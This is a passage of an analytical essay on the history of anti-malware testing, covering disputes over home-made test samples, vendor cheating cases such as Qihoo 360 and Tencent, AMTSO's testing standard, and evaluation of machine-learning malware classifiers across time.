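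Others, including Wells, the founder of the WildList, asked whether the variants were viruses at all (quoted in Sunbelt Blog's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing*). Changing a few bytes can break a program, and Consumer Reports had published little about how it made or checked its files. Harley (2006) explained in *AV Testing SANS virus creation* that if the files were broken, the highest scores would go to the products that raised the most false alarms, and the test would rank the products in the wrong order.

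Harley conceded to the magazine's defenders that scanners were much better at finding known viruses than new ones, and that it was legitimate to test how well they detected new viruses. He did not rule out writing a virus for research. But he argued that a retrospective test could answer the same question with real malware, which avoided the ethical problem and most of the doubt about whether the samples worked.

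Others replied that a product sold as able to stop unknown threats should be tested against them. Blue Boar argued on the funsec mailing list that a new virus was probably the best way to test a scanner meant to detect new viruses. Drsolly (2006) answered that it was one of the worst ways, about as good as throwing dice. Seltzer (2006), in *Ethics and Virus Testing*, wrote that Consumer Reports had done what many reviewers had considered but never tried.

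The validity objection seems to me the strongest of these, but it applies to how Consumer Reports ran its test, not to testing with newly written malware in general. A tester can run each altered sample and publish the evidence that it works. The safety objection depends on the sample, since a virus that copies itself is far more dangerous if it escapes than a program that does not. Harley similarly wrote in 2017 that fewer people might have tested with home-made malware if the industry had talked less about ethics and more about the technical problems.

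### Race to Zero

The dispute returned in 2008 with Race to Zero, a contest held during the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas. Race to Zero Organizers (2008) invited contestants to modify a set of existing viruses and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and upload the results to a website. The site ran each file through several antivirus engines, and the first team to get a sample past all of them won the round.

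According to BetaNews' *Commercial antivirus software rendered useless in hours* (2008), the contest used seven viruses, three exploits and five engines. The samples started with Stoned, a 20-year-old DOS virus, and grew harder to disguise. On the convention's forum, bogan recorded that one team finished in two hours and 20 minutes (an average of 14 minutes a sample) without using a debugger, a standard tool for examining how a program runs.

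Vendors objected again. Roger Thompson of AVG called the contest "a dumb idea" and told reporters that companies were already processing some 30,000 samples a day, according to ABC News' *Security Vendors Slam Defcon Virus Contest*. One organiser replied that they wanted to show that antivirus software alone was not a complete defence. The public was more sympathetic. Virus Bulletin's *Almost half of users think virus-writing contests are a good idea* (2008) reported that nearly half of the respondents to a poll thought such contests a useful way to expose problems in antivirus products.

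The contest was much closer to an adaptive attack than the Consumer Reports test. Contestants saw whether each file got through and could keep changing it until it did, as real malware authors do. They did not need to know how the engines worked. But they beat only scanning engines, and a complete product might have stopped some of the same files when they ran. The 14-minute result is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to evade file scanning than of how hard it is to infect a protected computer.

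### AMTSO's position in 2009

AMTSO's members discussed the issue in Prague in October 2009 and adopted a paper on it that week. The reissued version, *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), sets out the arguments on each side and endorses neither.

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as creating malware. Everyone agreed that writing a new program counts, even if it uses only known techniques. Members disagreed about whether it also counts to run an existing sample through a packer, change some of its bytes, or generate a file with a kit that criminals use. Some thought any altered file is a new variant. Others thought malware is defined by what it does, so a change that adds no new behaviour does not create new malware.

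The two sides also disagreed about what a tester could learn. Critics pointed out that more than 45,000 unique samples were appearing every day, so testers didn't need to make their own. Packing 1,000 samples in ten ways would produce 10,000 files but hardly ten times as much information. Criminals also used private packers that testers didn't have. Supporters replied that a tester who alters a sample knows exactly what has changed. If a product detects the original but misses the packed version, the packer is the likely reason, and the tester has found a specific weakness without waiting for a criminal to find it.

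I think the supporters were right about this narrower use. It shows whether detection survives a particular change, though it doesn't estimate how often a product will protect its users. AMTSO's principles forbid testers to create new malware, but the 2018 text says there are legitimate reasons to alter existing malware for a test.

### The Advanced Threat Protection Test

Most published tests now use threats found on the internet. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 products and checked whether each threat changed the test system. Seven products earned the top award, according to AAP's *Real-World Threats Demand Real Results* (2026). AV-Comparatives also runs a smaller test with attacks built by its own staff, a practice that would have been unlikely in 2006.

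AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025) ran 15 attacks on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Each tried to open a command-and-control channel, which lets an attacker operate the victim's computer. The attack code came from the hacking toolkits Metasploit and PowerShell Empire and from a commercial tool. The testers combined each of these three sources with five ways of getting in: a malicious link, an email attachment, a stolen account, a trusted partner's access and a removable drive.

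The testers then disguised the code. Some attacks were encrypted until they ran, some waited before acting, and several used "unhooking", which removes the monitoring points that security products place inside running programs. A product failed if the attacker obtained a stable connection. The laboratory also checked whether any product was simply blocking all scripts or attachments, and none was.

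| Product | Attacks stopped, of 15 | Attacks with no recorded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 15 | none |
| ESET | 15 | none |
| Avast | 13 | 7, 8, 10 |
| AVG | 13 | 7, 8, 10 |
| G Data | 13 | 10, 11 |
| Kaspersky | 13 | 5, 8 |
| Norton | 13 | 8, 10 |
| Avira | 12 | 6, 11, 15 |

Avast and AVG each failed to detect three attacks but lost only two points, because a product also earns the point if it shows no alert but the attacker gets no connection. G Data uses Bitdefender's engine yet missed two attacks that Bitdefender stopped, a difference that a test of the engine alone could not have shown.

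These are good scores, but vendors in the laboratory's main series could opt out beforehand, and only the confident ones stayed. AV-Comparatives gives its lowest award for stopping just five attacks because, in its experience, many consumer products do poorly against such techniques. Fifteen attacks are also too few to rank products precisely. A product that stopped 90% of such attacks in the long run would have about a one in five chance of stopping all 15. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, and six of the eight products let at least two through.

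The design answers most of the objections to the Consumer Reports test. The testers confirm that each connection works, and they choose techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that real attackers have used. The attacks connect to the testers' own machine and don't need to copy themselves, so a leak would be less dangerous. The testers put new disguises on mostly existing attack code, so whether the attacks count as new malware depends on which side of the 2009 argument one takes.

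### One set of attacks for every product

The Advanced Threat Protection Test runs the same 15 attacks against all eight products, so it is still not an adaptive evaluation in the sense neural network researchers use. The testers know how security products generally work, and unhooking targets a defence that many products share. But they don't study a particular product, such as Bitdefender, to design an attack that beats it, or revise an attack that it has stopped. AV-Comparatives says it would take countermeasures if a product adapted to the test environment, but their purpose would be to prevent cheating rather than to find the product's weakest point.

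A perfect score therefore means that a product stopped 15 difficult attacks built for products in general. It is weak evidence of how the product would fare against a skilled attacker who spent a week on it alone. The attacks also lose their value as tests once vendors have seen them, and AV-Comparatives expects that many of the attacks that products missed no longer work.

Testers have a good reason to use the same attacks on every product, because AMTSO's principles require equal treatment and identical attacks are the simplest way to provide it. In an adaptive test, equal treatment would have to mean equal effort, such as spending the same number of hours attacking each product. Race to Zero measured effort this way, though against five engines at once. The results of such a test would depend partly on the attackers' skill, and a vendor whose product was beaten quickly could complain that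 it had been given the more skilled attackers.

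## How vendors gamed the tests and what rules followed, 2008–2026

Running the same attacks on every product is fair only if vendors submit the products they sell. High scores bring in customers, and raising a score can be cheaper than improving the product. *Anti-malware testing undercover* (Corrons and Zwienenberg, 2016) described many ways vendors had raised their scores without improving their products, based partly on what testers reported. Luis Corrons and Righard Zwienenberg themselves worked for vendors, Panda and ESET respectively. They didn't name the offenders, so readers can't check most of their examples, but the main testing laboratories had exposed two similar cases in 2015.

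### Products that behave differently in a test

The simplest trick is to send the tester a golden sample, the industry's term for a version of the product made to do well in a test and not given to ordinary users.

A vendor can get the same effect with a single build if the product can recognise a test. Some testers name each malware file by its hash, a string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Corrons and Zwienenberg knew of products that detected a file named by its hash but missed it under a normal name. Other products found a few malicious files in a folder and then flagged everything else there, which works well on a tester's malware collection but would flag clean files among a user's documents. Some recognised a speed test and switched off normal detection to run faster.

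Testers can catch these tricks by changing a detail that should not affect detection, such as a file's name. If a product detects 99% of files when they are named by their hashes but only 80% of the same files when they have ordinary names, 19 percentage points of its score came from recognising the test.

Cloud services make cheating harder to catch. A security product can send its vendor data on which files are on a machine, which web addresses it visits, and its licence key and IP address. A vendor that had identified a laboratory's machines could change the settings on those machines alone. It could add detections that no other customer receives, or hold back doubtful ones while the laboratory checks for false positives. Renaming files would not expose this, because the product would be responding to the machine. Laboratories that run the same tests in the same order every month are easier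 to identify. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe what vendors could do, not what any particular vendor did, and conclude that testers now depend on vendors' good faith.

### Knowing or choosing the samples

A vendor that knows the samples in advance can game a test without a special build. Vendors have asked to buy testers' malware collections before a test. Some laboratories gave paying customers a large collection and later drew the test set from it. If the collection holds 50,000 files and the test uses 1,000 of them, the vendor can get a perfect score by writing signatures for all 50,000, even though it doesn't know which 1,000 will be used.

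Licensing can unintentionally leak test samples. If vendor A uses vendor Z's scanning engine and cloud service, and the laboratory tests A's product first, Z's servers receive details of the files that Z's engine missed. Z can then add detection for those files before the laboratory tests Z's own product.

Vendors can also plant samples. If a tester relies on certain products' verdicts to choose samples, the vendor of one of those products can create harmless files, flag them as malware and wait for them to enter the test set, where competitors are penalized for not flagging them. A vendor can also raise a competitor's false-positive count by giving the tester harmless software that it knows the competitor flags.

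Kaspersky showed in a 2010 experiment how easily vendors copy each other's mistakes (Krebs on Security, 2015). A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, which shares its data with vendors, that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Other vendors then began flagging them too. In 2015, Reuters quoted anonymous former employees who said Kaspersky had also tricked competitors into flagging harmless files, which the company denied.

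Other vendors pressured testers. One failed a test, offered the tester a large sum for a certificate, and got a certificate elsewhere when the tester refused. Another asked for a private test that the laboratory would publish only if the product did well. A product with a 20% chance of passing any one test has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five (1 − 0.8⁵), so a vendor that can hide its failures can make a poor product look acceptable. One well-known tester told Corrons and Zwienenberg that vendors had threatened to sue if it published their results or refused to improve them.

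### Where tuning becomes cheating

Vendors also change their products openly to suit the tests, sometimes to users' benefit. Antivirus software once scanned almost every file a computer accessed, which slowed the machine noticeably. In response to speed tests, vendors began scanning only when there was some risk of infection. Some then cut scanning further to gain a few more points, which weakened detection.

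Many of Corrons and Zwienenberg's examples are hard to classify. Some products stop scanning while an installer runs, because speed tests often measure how long it takes to install an office suite. Others scan the whole disk during their own installation so they can skip those files when a speed test starts. Several well-known vendors chose default settings that scored well and then advised users to change them for better protection.

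Exploit tests have the same problem. A vendor can write simple detections for the standard attacks in Metasploit, the hacking toolkit, and score highly without being able to stop other exploits. AV-Comparatives makes this shortcut less useful by disguising the attack code in its Advanced Threat Protection Test. Folder scans had an even larger effect, leading vendors over three decades to spend time writing signatures for huge numbers of inactive files that threatened nobody.

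A reasonable way to distinguish tuning from cheating is to check whether a feature responds to conditions that users also meet. Skipping files that have not changed since the last scan is tuning, because it speeds up everyone's computer, but it is cheating to skip a program because its name is on a list of the tester's tools, even if every customer receives the same list. Tuning can still leave users less protected, but the tester is measuring the product as it behaves in normal use.

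### Qihoo 360

Qihoo 360, a Chinese company, had more than 500 million monthly users of its PC products at the end of 2014. Its antivirus product had long ranked in the middle, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*, but early in 2015 it tied for first place with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in an AV-Test evaluation. On 20 April, an anonymous article in Chinese accused the company of cheating. The author claimed to be independent, but the article appeared on a publishing platform owned by Baidu, one of Qihoo's competitors. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) reported that the article prompted AV-Comparatives to investigate. AV-Test and Virus Bulletin joined the investigation.

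Qihoo's product contained four detection engines, including its own, called QVM, and one licensed from Bitdefender. According to the laboratories' joint findings, which Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes, every version Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had the opposite settings. Their test data indicated that the public versions' settings gave users considerably less protection and probably more false positives. Users could turn on the Bitdefender engine themselves, but most people never change the defaults, which is why most tests use them.

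The laboratories got the software from Qihoo because it was not widely available outside China, according to Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat*. Downloading it themselves from Qihoo's websites might not have helped, because some apparently public pages there had copies with the test settings. A tester would have needed to download the product the way an ordinary Chinese customer did.

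When the laboratories asked for an explanation, Qihoo admitted to other adjustments. It had turned on detection of cracked software and fake licence key generators, and had directed cloud lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. It did not confirm that the engine settings also differed until the laboratories had asked several more times. On 30 April the laboratories revoked every certification and ranking they had given its products that year.

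Qihoo called the accusation "without merit". According to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*, the company denied giving the laboratories a different version from the one its customers used. But it also said the public version used Qihoo's own engine, because most users' devices had little computing power, while the test version used another company's engine "to satisfy lab conditions". It said it had declared these settings when it submitted the product and the laboratories had confirmed them.

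The company also argued that the tests reflected Western habits. It said that the laboratories counted some add-ons popular in China as malware even though they had legitimate uses, and that all Chinese vendors therefore modified their products for foreign tests. On 4 May it announced that it was leaving AV-Comparatives' tests, whose standards it called outdated.

The point about add-ons has some merit, because vendors can reasonably disagree about whether a program is malicious. That might justify changing how the product treats add-ons, but it doesn't explain why Qihoo replaced its main engine. The two sides also disagree about whether Qihoo declared the settings in advance. Even if it did, people who chose the product for its test results would have installed it with the better engine switched off.

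Qihoo accused Baidu and Tencent of gaming the tests too. The laboratories found settings labelled with the names of test laboratories in both companies' code, and similar ones in Qihoo's products. They found no evidence that these settings gave any product a significant advantage, and accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations.

### Tencent

Tencent was cleared only briefly. The laboratories had so far looked for manipulation of protection tests, and AV-Test now examined its own speed tests too. Its chief executive, Andreas Marx, told iTnews that Tencent's speed had improved sharply from one month to the next (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*). AV-Test found that Tencent's scanner used file names to recognise and ignore all the programs in the benchmark. Some were common, such as Acrobat Reader, but others were obscure. When AV-Test renamed the programs, Tencent's product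 slowed significantly.

Tencent had also extended the list each month to cover exactly the programs in the next benchmark. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin said in The Register's *Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests* (2015) that secrecy was very difficult because the product sent so much data back to the company. If Tencent learned about the changes from that data, the case shows that vendors can use cloud telemetry to follow a test. Whether they can also use it to raise detection scores remains untested here, because Tencent's manipulation affected speed.

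Unlike Qihoo, Tencent gave customers and testers the same feature. The laboratories found it in all recent public versions, so comparing the test copy with a customer's copy would not have revealed it. According to the statement quoted in Graham Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (2015), the feature gave ordinary users minimal benefit and could reduce their protection. Malware authors who discovered the list could have given their programs one of the ignored names.

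The laboratories revoked the affected awards from 2015 and promised stricter controls. But each investigation had started with an obvious clue, an article in one case and a sudden jump in speed in the other. A vendor that improved its score more gradually might have escaped notice.

### The samples supplied by Cylance

Cylance, an American company, sold a product that used machine learning to estimate whether a file was malicious. It encouraged potential customers to run their own tests and gave some of them malware to use. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* summarises a 2017 report by the news site Ars Technica on an engineer who ran such a test with 48 files from Cylance. Cylance's product detected all 48, and its competitors detected fewer. Nine files looked doubtful, and when the customer, Ars Technica and other researchers examined them, they found malware in only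 two. The engineer suspected that Cylance had supplied bogus malware that only its own product would flag.

A competitor that stopped all 41 working samples and correctly ignored the seven harmless files would have scored 85%, while Cylance scored 100% by flagging everything. Cylance's false-positive rate was therefore 100%. SecurityWeek reported it as about 14.5%, which is the share of harmless files in the test set.

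Cylance's *The Truth on Broken Samples* (2017) said the company had broken the samples by accident. Cylance had downloaded files that at least ten antivirus products detected, then run them through automated packers to make them look new, which sometimes broke files that were already packed. It had made the samples for its own tests but later began sharing them with partners and prospective customers. Cylance said it had fixed the process months earlier and now checked that each sample worked.

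This explanation is plausible, and in 2006 critics of Consumer Reports had suspected the same fault in its samples. But the test favoured Cylance, whether or not anyone intended it to, because the company chose the samples and its product happened to flag the broken ones. The customer discovered the problem only because an engineer examined the files.

Cylance had a better argument for altering samples at all. Criminals constantly repack malware, while vendors often already know the files in shared collections. An unnamed tester told SecurityWeek that samples from vendors, VirusTotal or large companies could put Cylance at a disadvantage, but he believed most laboratories found their own samples by monitoring threats. Vikram Phatak, who ran the testing company NSS Labs, defended Cylance's approach and criticised only how Cylance had carried it out. John Shaw of Sophos, a Cylance competitor,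 replied that a customer could hardly run a realistic and statistically meaningful test alone.

Customers had few independent comparisons to use instead. Corrons, also a competitor, said that Cylance refused comparative tests unless it could impose its own method. Sophos (2016) had published a video comparing its own product with a copy of Cylance's that a reseller provided. Sophos said it removed the video after Cylance raised concerns about the licence and threatened the reseller with "retribution" if the video stayed up.

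### AMTSO's Testing Protocol Standard

In May 2017 AMTSO's members took the next step towards a formal testing standard. *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* (Jacob, 2017) reported that controversies over recent tests had shown the need for one. AMTSO approved version 1.0 of the standard on 22 May 2018. The table below follows version 1.2, *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (AMTSO, 2019). By January 2026 the current version was 1.3.

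The standard applies to published tests. Before a test, the tester announces a plan that explains the test's purpose, method and scoring. Vendors can then become "participants", which gives them the right to check how the tester has configured their product and to comment on the results. In return, they must disclose certain information and sign a statement that their disclosures are complete. The tester can still include a vendor's product if the vendor declines to participate.

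| Subject and clause | Rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Golden samples (2.2.14, 7.1.3) | Participants must tell the tester about any material difference between the tested product and the one users get. | Requires disclosure but does not ban the difference. |
| Features that distort tests (7.1.2) | Participants must disclose them, including features that respond to testers' file or folder names. | Depends on the vendor's honesty. |
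| Changes during a test (8.1.1) | No vendor may revise its product with the "specific intent" of affecting the test. Tuning a feature to a known test environment is one example. | Intent is hard to prove, and ordinary updates remain legal. |
| Access to samples (8.2.1) | Showing samples to only some vendors beforehand is unfair. Testers should disclose shared sources that only some vendors can use. | Does not rule out showing every vendor the samples. |
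| Provenance (6.1.11) | The tester must give reasonable information about where samples come from. | The tester can withhold details that would let vendors influence the test. |
| Commentary (9.1.1) | Participants may comment on the test on AMTSO's website, and the tester may reply once to each comment. | Other vendors may explain only why they did not participate. |
| Disputes (6.1.9, 9.2.4) | The tester must state in advance who can dispute results, and must disclose unequal access. | The tester may offer disputes only to paying clients. |

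The golden-sample rule would have applied to Qihoo if the company had been a participant. Qihoo would have had to tell the laboratories about the different engine settings and sign a statement, which would have made it harder to dispute later what it had declared. But clause 7.2 lets participants mark disclosures as confidential, and testers have to publish only the others. A vendor could therefore tell the tester about a golden sample without readers of the results finding out. A careful tester would refuse to test it, but the disclosure clause doesn't require that.

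Under the standard, Tencent, as a test participant, would have had to disclose its list of ignored programs, and adding programs to the list during a benchmark would have broken the ban on changes meant to affect a test. AMTSO could not have enforced either rule without first finding the list, as AV-Test did by renaming files, and the standard doesn't require such checks.

The provenance rule addresses only part of the Cylance problem. If a vendor commissions a published test and supplies the samples, the tester must disclose this. But AMTSO doesn't certify private tests, including those that customers run with malware supplied by a vendor before deciding what to buy.

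The clause on disputes also allows unequal treatment as long as the tester discloses it. Suppose products A and B each stop 388 of 400 samples (97%), and four samples that A missed and B flagged turn out to be harmless. If A's vendor disputes them and the tester removes them for everyone, A will score 388 out of 396 (98.0%) and B 384 out of 396 (97.0%). This correction is fair, but B may also have missed four harmless files that A flagged. If only A's vendor has paid for disputes, those files will stay in the test, and two equally good products will finish a point apart.

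### What certification covers

When AMTSO certifies a test, it confirms that the tester followed this procedure. According to a notice at the start of the standard, it is not meant to "assure the accuracy of test results". A tester could publish its plan on time, treat all vendors equally, disclose its funding and still use a test set full of broken samples.

AMTSO's schedule leaves little time to check the results themselves. The organisation promises to finish its review within two business days after the test is complete and all disputes and comments are in. It relies on documents and on statements signed by the tester and the participants. It also promises to defend compliant tests publicly against accusations of improper behaviour, which may lead readers to think it has checked more than it has.

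AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) shows how much freedom the standard leaves. It uses AMTSO's template to plan six monthly tests that year. The method is strict in some respects. AVLab runs each sample on an unprotected machine and uses more than 100 rules to decide whether it is malicious. Products must now stop 99.6% of samples to earn the top certificate, up from 99%.

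But the plan lets vendors opt out after giving feedback, if they state a reason. If a vendor disputes a result, the two sides can agree to remove the questionable samples, withhold the product's results or publish them without naming the product. These options can settle honest disagreements, but they can also hide bad results. If enough vendors used them, the published scores would overstate how well the tested products did.

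AVLab also suggests that vendors who publish threat statistics should use its server's IP address to exclude its tests from their figures, so that test infections aren't mistaken for real ones. But vendors who know the address can also identify the tester's machines, which they would need to do to cheat in the way Corrons and Zwienenberg described. Nothing in the plan indicates that any vendor has used the address to cheat.

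### The NSS Labs lawsuit

Vendors had a large part in writing these rules. They outnumber testers in AMTSO, according to the law firm Schwabe's *Ruling Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against AMTSO*. Of the 15 people listed in the working group for version 1.2, ten came from vendors, two from testing laboratories, two from AMTSO and one from AppEsteem, which certifies software. There are good reasons to involve vendors, since they know how their products work and lose money when tests are careless. But they also have an interest in rules that make it harder to publish bad results.

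NSS Labs had contributed to an earlier version of the standard but opposed its adoption. In 2017, the American vendor CrowdStrike had already asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its Falcon product, because it thought the test was faulty and incomplete. According to TechTarget, the judge refused, and NSS Labs published its report, which gave Falcon a "caution" rating.

On 18 September 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO under competition law. It accused the vendors of agreeing to boycott testers that did not follow AMTSO's standard. The standard was officially voluntary, but a laboratory that can't get products to test has little choice but to follow it. NSS Labs also alleged that the vendors had threatened to stop doing business with testers that voted against the standard, according to Competition Policy International's *NSS Labs files antitrust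 suit against multiple cybersecurity vendors*.

CrowdStrike settled before the court ruled. NSS Labs admitted that its Falcon results were inaccurate, as Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* reported, and it retracted them and apologised. The admission supported the vendors' complaint that testers could publish damaging mistakes, but it did not establish whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

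Symantec argued that the complaint did not amount to a valid legal claim, but its motion did not contest the allegation that a conspiracy existed. The judge dismissed the complaint in August 2019. TechTarget reported that NSS Labs had not shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market as a whole, as competition law requires, or that ESET and AMTSO took part. *Symantec, Cyber Standards Org Delete Lab's Antitrust Suit* (Koenig, 2019) reported that the judge also found that the standard might have legitimate justifications.

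The judge allowed NSS Labs to amend its complaint. Wilson Sonsini (2019), the firm that represented Symantec, reported that NSS Labs did so in October and that the defendants asked the court to dismiss the amended complaint in November. On 3 December NSS Labs withdrew the case, keeping the right to bring it again. No court had therefore decided whether the vendors had threatened anyone, or whether the standard was fair.

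Parts of the standard protect testers against the conduct NSS Labs alleged. Participants may not interfere with a tester's use of legally obtained products, and AMTSO commits to defending testers' right to examine any product. But the ban on interference applies only to participants, so it protects testers least against vendors that reject a test from the start.

### Vendors who stay away

Vendors can also avoid bad results by not taking part. Under AMTSO's standard, a tester may include a product even if its vendor objects, unless the test plan offers a right to opt out. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the ATT&CK Evaluations, which depend more on vendors' cooperation. Its staff imitate the methods of known attackers and record how each participating product responds.

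Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 evaluation of products for large organisations, though all three had taken part before. Each said it wanted to concentrate on developing its products. That may be true, since preparing for an evaluation takes engineers' time, but a vendor that expected a poor result could give the same reason, and buyers have no way to tell the difference.

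## Malware detectors that learn: testing across time and against realistic evasion, 2014–2026

Academic researchers have often published scores for malware classifiers that were too high because of how they divided their data. Most of the tricks vendors have used to inflate scores don't apply here, because the researchers usually have no product to sell and often build or rebuild the classifiers themselves.

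### How a classifier learns to recognise malware

Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, describe a typical training process. They collected more than 3.2 million files, most of them Windows programs, and trained a classifier in four steps:

1. Label each file. They called a file malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products on VirusTotal detected it. They called it harmless if no product did in a new scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared, and discarded the files in between.
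2. Turn each file into a list of 2,568 numbers, called features, such as its size and how often certain pieces of text occur in it.
3. Fit a model to the labelled lists. Theirs combined 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.
4. Choose a threshold. The model gives every file a score, and a higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed malware.

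The labels are based on other products' verdicts, a weakness that AMTSO warned testers about. If every product still misses a malicious file after a month, the dataset lists it as harmless, and a classifier that flags it is scored as wrong. Discarding the disputed files also makes the test easier, since they are probably the hardest to classify.

### Why a random split inflates the score

To test a classifier, researchers set some labelled files aside and train on the rest. They have often chosen the test files at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, for example, they divide the data into ten random parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part.

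If malware samples are split randomly into training and test sets, the classifier trains on some files that appeared after the ones it is tested on. Most malware belongs to families of related programs, and a random split puts members of nearly every family into the training set. A classifier on a real computer also has to handle families that did not exist when its vendor trained it. Researchers call this change in the data over time concept drift.

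Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They retested two well-known classifiers: DREBIN, which checks an app for a long list of features, and MaMaDroid, which models how the functions in an app call one another. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged apps that really are malicious) with recall (the detection rate):

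F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Split | Malware in training and test sets | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random | 10% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 90% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015–2016 | 10% | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row resembles real use, since about 10% of Android apps are malicious. The score in the third row is almost as high as in the first, but a program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on a test set with 90% malware and 0.18 on one with 10%. The MaMaDroid paper had reported a score of up to 0.99 on a set that was 86% malware.

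Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Within each test period, the harmless and malicious files must come from the same dates. Otherwise the classifier may learn to recognise an app's age, for example from Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. The original MaMaDroid data broke this rule.
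- The share of malware in the test set must match the share in the real world. The researchers used 10% because estimates for Android ranged from 6% to 18.8%.

Changing the share of malware in the training set sometimes helps. Raising it to 50% for MaMaDroid increased its average score over the two test years from 0.32 to 0.53, but also increased its false positives from 274 to 4,160.

### Measuring decay with the area under time

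A single score for two years hides how quickly a classifier gets worse. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score it every month and summarise the results as the area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2, for k = 1 to N − 1

Here f is the chosen score (such as F1), xₖ is the kth test month, and N is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages the results. A classifier with a perfect score every month has an AUT of 1.

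Take two invented classifiers with these monthly F1 scores:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

For A, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.76, 0.69, 0.64 and 0.61, so its AUT is 3.55 / 5 = 0.71. B's AUT is 0.75, which makes it the better choice for someone who won't update the classifier for six months. Over the first two months, A's AUT is 0.85 and B's is 0.79, so A is better for a vendor that retrains every two months.

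The real classifiers showed the same pattern. Over 24 months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network that used DREBIN's features reached 0.64, although DREBIN beat it in the first few months. Most of the errors were missed malware. DREBIN missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

Retraining recovers much of the loss. Each month, Pendlebury and colleagues labelled only the 1% of new apps that DREBIN was least certain about, then retrained it. This took 709 labels over two years and raised its AUT from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 apps raised it to 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps would take about nine days, and labelling all of them would take about 900.

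A classifier that nobody updates is like the frozen product in a retrospective test, so its score understates what a well-maintained product would achieve. However, *TESSERACT* (2024), the extended version of the study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

### EMBER2024 and files that every product missed

Joyce and colleagues' more recent data suggest that drift can be slow. They trained a classifier on files from 52 weeks, starting in September 2023, and tested it on files from the following 12. It detected 94.48% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they concluded that it could withstand several weeks of drift.

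This result doesn't contradict the Android study, which covered two years and different software. The researchers removed near-identical files only within each week, so the test set may contain close copies of training files from earlier weeks. Such copies are realistic, because old malware keeps circulating, but they make the test easier. A false-positive rate of 1% is also too high for most products.

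The dataset's most useful addition is a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. At least five unrelated products detected each file in a later scan. Joyce and colleagues found that, in the ordinary test set, the classifier rated a randomly chosen harmless file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen malicious one about 0.3% of the time. When the malicious files came from the challenge set, this happened 4.6% of the time, about fifteen times as often.

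Age alone doesn't explain the difference, because the challenge files came from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data. The researchers also tested 2,709 files from 75 families that were absent from the training set. They calculated the average precision of the classifier's warnings across different thresholds, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the challenge set, even though the challenge set contained a larger share of malware, which normally raises this measure. Files that had already got past other detectors were therefore much harder to recognise than files from new families.

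### The AI ATAC 1 trial

*AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of commercial detectors that the US Navy commissioned. Vendors entered four products that used machine learning. The researchers added a detector that monitors network traffic, a learned algorithm from a security company and, for comparison, two signature-based products.

They tested all eight detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. In each of the 800,000 trials, they delivered one file to a fresh virtual machine, waited about 90 seconds, ran the file, and waited again, so the detector could catch it before or after it ran. Running about 2,000 machines at once cut the time from an estimated four and a half years to 15 hours per detector.

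Most of the malware came from a public collection, but about 1,000 Windows programs were new to everyone.

| Detector | All malware detected | Public Windows programs | New Windows programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned product 1 | 44.8% | 80.7% | 45.5% |
| Learned product 2 | 46.8% | 87.9% | 40.1% |
| Learned product 3 | 50.6% | 59.8% | 38.1% |
| Learned product 4 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 27.8% |
| Learned network detector | 79.1% | 90.8% | 59.4% |
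| Learned algorithm | 60.0% | 93.6% | 59.7% |
| Signature product 1 | 48.7% | 68.2% | 3.8% |
| Signature product 2 | 64.9% | 76.6% | 4.4% |

The signature products did about as well as the learned ones on public malware but missed nearly all the new programs. A test using only public files would have hidden the main advantage of machine learning.

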